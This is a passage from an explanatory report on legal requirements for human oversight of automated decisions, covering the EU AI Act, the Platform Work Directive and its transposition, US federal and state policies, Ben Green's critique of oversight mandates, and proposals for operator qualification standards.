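The logs may not contain everything an employer needs to measure overrides, because Article 26 doesn't require a record of what the operator thought before seeing the recommendation or why they rejected it. Six months of logs may also be too little to compare operators before and after a course, so an employer should keep them longer if data protection law allows. Breaking the rules on high-risk systems can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Dennstädt and colleagues.

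Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions. Levitina (2024) argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that both laws fall short on the quality of human oversight and on how overseers fit into an organisation's governance.

### The Platform Work Directive

Companies such as Uber and Deliveroo face more detailed rules when they use algorithms to manage workers. Article 10 of the European Union's Platform Work Directive requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee automated decisions. These staff need the competence, training and authority to do this work, including to override the system. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing this work. Article 26 of the AI Act has no such protection, so a doctor who loses a bonus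 for overriding a diagnostic tool would have to rely on other laws.

A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. If a platform finds that a decision infringed someone's rights, or finds a high risk of discrimination, it must change the system or, if necessary, stop using it.

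A platform could comply by giving its reviewers the full record of each case, a written power to reverse the software's decision and regular training. But the directive doesn't define "sufficient" staff or set a minimum time per case. If one reviewer had to decide 400 suspensions in an eight-hour day, they would have 72 seconds for each. At that pace, the reviewer would formally make every decision but could do little more than approve the software's choice.

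Drivers and couriers who refuse a job don't get the overseers' protection. They can ask for an explanation of an automated decision and request a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. The platform has to correct the decision only if it infringed the worker's rights, and a rule that denies a driver a bonus for refusing a dangerous passenger might not infringe them. The directive protects workers from retaliation for complaining. It also requires platforms to give workers a private way to contact each other, which could help them share the kind of advice that Uber and Lyft drivers exchanged on forums.

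A directive generally doesn't bind private companies in a country until that country has *transposed* it, meaning written it into national law. The deadline was 2 December 2026. The Hungarian news site 444 reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it. Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had transposed parts of the directive. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, a separate issue from overseeing algorithms.

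Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft law by late November. The Commission can take countries that miss the deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for being late in writing a directive on whistle-blowers into national law. Meanwhile, a platform that works in several countries has to check the law in each one.

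### Federal agencies in the United States

A White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) policy for US federal agencies treats AI as *high-impact* when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. For these uses, agencies must give operators sufficient and periodic training, assessment and oversight. The policy recommends, but doesn't require, training specific to the system and to how the agency uses it.

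This policy comes closer than Article 4 of the AI Act to requiring the kind of training that helped operators in experiments. An agency could comply with a yearly course on the particular tool, followed by practice cases with right and wrong outputs. But the policy lets each agency decide how often to train people and sets no pass mark. A quiz about the agency's rules might count as an assessment even if it didn't test whether people could spot a mistake.

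Agencies had a year from April 2025 to put these practices in place, and must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply. Limited pilots can be exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work.

In hiring, whether the training duty applies can depend on how officials use the AI's output. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* describes guidance of 27 August 2026 from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which applies OMB Memorandum M-25-21. OPM generally doesn't consider a tool that summarizes applications high-impact if the official independently reviews the underlying record and decides on that basis, but the tool is high-impact if the official just approves its output.

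OPM's distinction is sensible but hard to check, because both officials may sign the file in the same way. It can also free agencies from having to train the people who most need the skill. An agency that classifies a tool as not high-impact, because its officials review applications independently, no longer has to train them under OMB's rules for high-impact AI. The agency must document the classification, and could also test it by leaving a qualification out of some practice summaries and seeing whether officials find it in the record.

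The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) recently narrowed its rule to match the OMB policy. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that DHS used to require human oversight of AI that affected safety or rights, and of AI used for significant or final decisions. It now requires oversight for high-impact uses, and its chief AI officer can waive the department's own requirements. DHS still prohibits relying only on AI output to arrest someone or deny them a government benefit.

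### State laws on employment decisions

The federal policy doesn't cover private employers, but some state laws do. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers or applicants, and required them to give notice when they use it for decisions such as hiring and promotion. California civil rights regulations that took effect in October 2025 apply the state's discrimination law to automated employment decisions and require employers to keep records for four years. An employer can comply with either state's rules without training staff on when to override a tool, although trained reviewers might help it avoid discrimination.

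California's privacy agency adopted rules in 2025 that come closer to defining competent oversight. Businesses already using such tools must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules impose extra duties on businesses that make significant decisions, including hiring decisions, without enough human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision, but the rules don't set a test for any of these.

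### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and found two main problems. First, people generally can't do what the policies expect of them, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. Second, the promise of human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools. An agency can answer complaints about a tool's errors by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. If the official follows a bad recommendation, the agency can blame the official instead of its own choice to use the tool.

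Much of the evidence supports the first point. In a study by Lyell and colleagues, students missed more dangerous medicines when the software failed to flag them. In another by Angelova and colleagues, most of the bail judges made worse decisions than the algorithm. Uber's test car in Tempe illustrates the second problem outside government, because Uber relied on its operator to make up for software that wasn't ready.

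Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the plan through a democratic process before the agency could go ahead. This would reverse the usual burden of proof, since an agency could no longer assume that its staff will catch errors.

People can sometimes oversee algorithms well. Allegheny County's hotline staff made up for many faulty risk scores, and practice with missed alarms helped the Berlin students handle the next one much better. These results count against dismissing human oversight in general, because its success depends on what operators know and how they have practised. They are consistent with Green's proposal, which would allow oversight where evidence supports it.

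A stronger objection is that if a tool makes fewer mistakes than unaided staff, people will suffer avoidable errors while the agency gathers evidence about its overseers. The agency could justify such a tool by its overall results, without claiming that staff will catch its remaining mistakes. Green's proposal would still be useful then, because the public could judge the tool by what it actually does.

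### Qualification standards

Testing operators is one way to provide the evidence Green wants. Kahn and colleagues argue that organisations can reduce automation bias through training, design and processes, and call for qualification standards that test how well users understand a system. Such a standard could make the AI Act's phrase "necessary competence" more specific. For example, a hospital might require doctors who use prescribing software to catch a set share of wrong alerts and accept a set share of right ones, then qualify again after a major update.

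The pass marks would have to vary with the harm each kind of mistake can do, so a single figure for all AI systems would make little sense. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest a more flexible approach, in which the technical standards supporting the AI Act would refer to the latest research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable. A regulator could also apply a pass mark to a whole department, since a short test gives little information about any one doctor.

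A qualification can't guarantee that people will use their skills at work. Lack of training didn't explain the Tempe operator's failure, so a standard for individual operators probably wouldn't have prevented that crash. To prevent such failures, a standard would also have to set conditions for employers, such as limits on shifts and regular checks of operators' live work.
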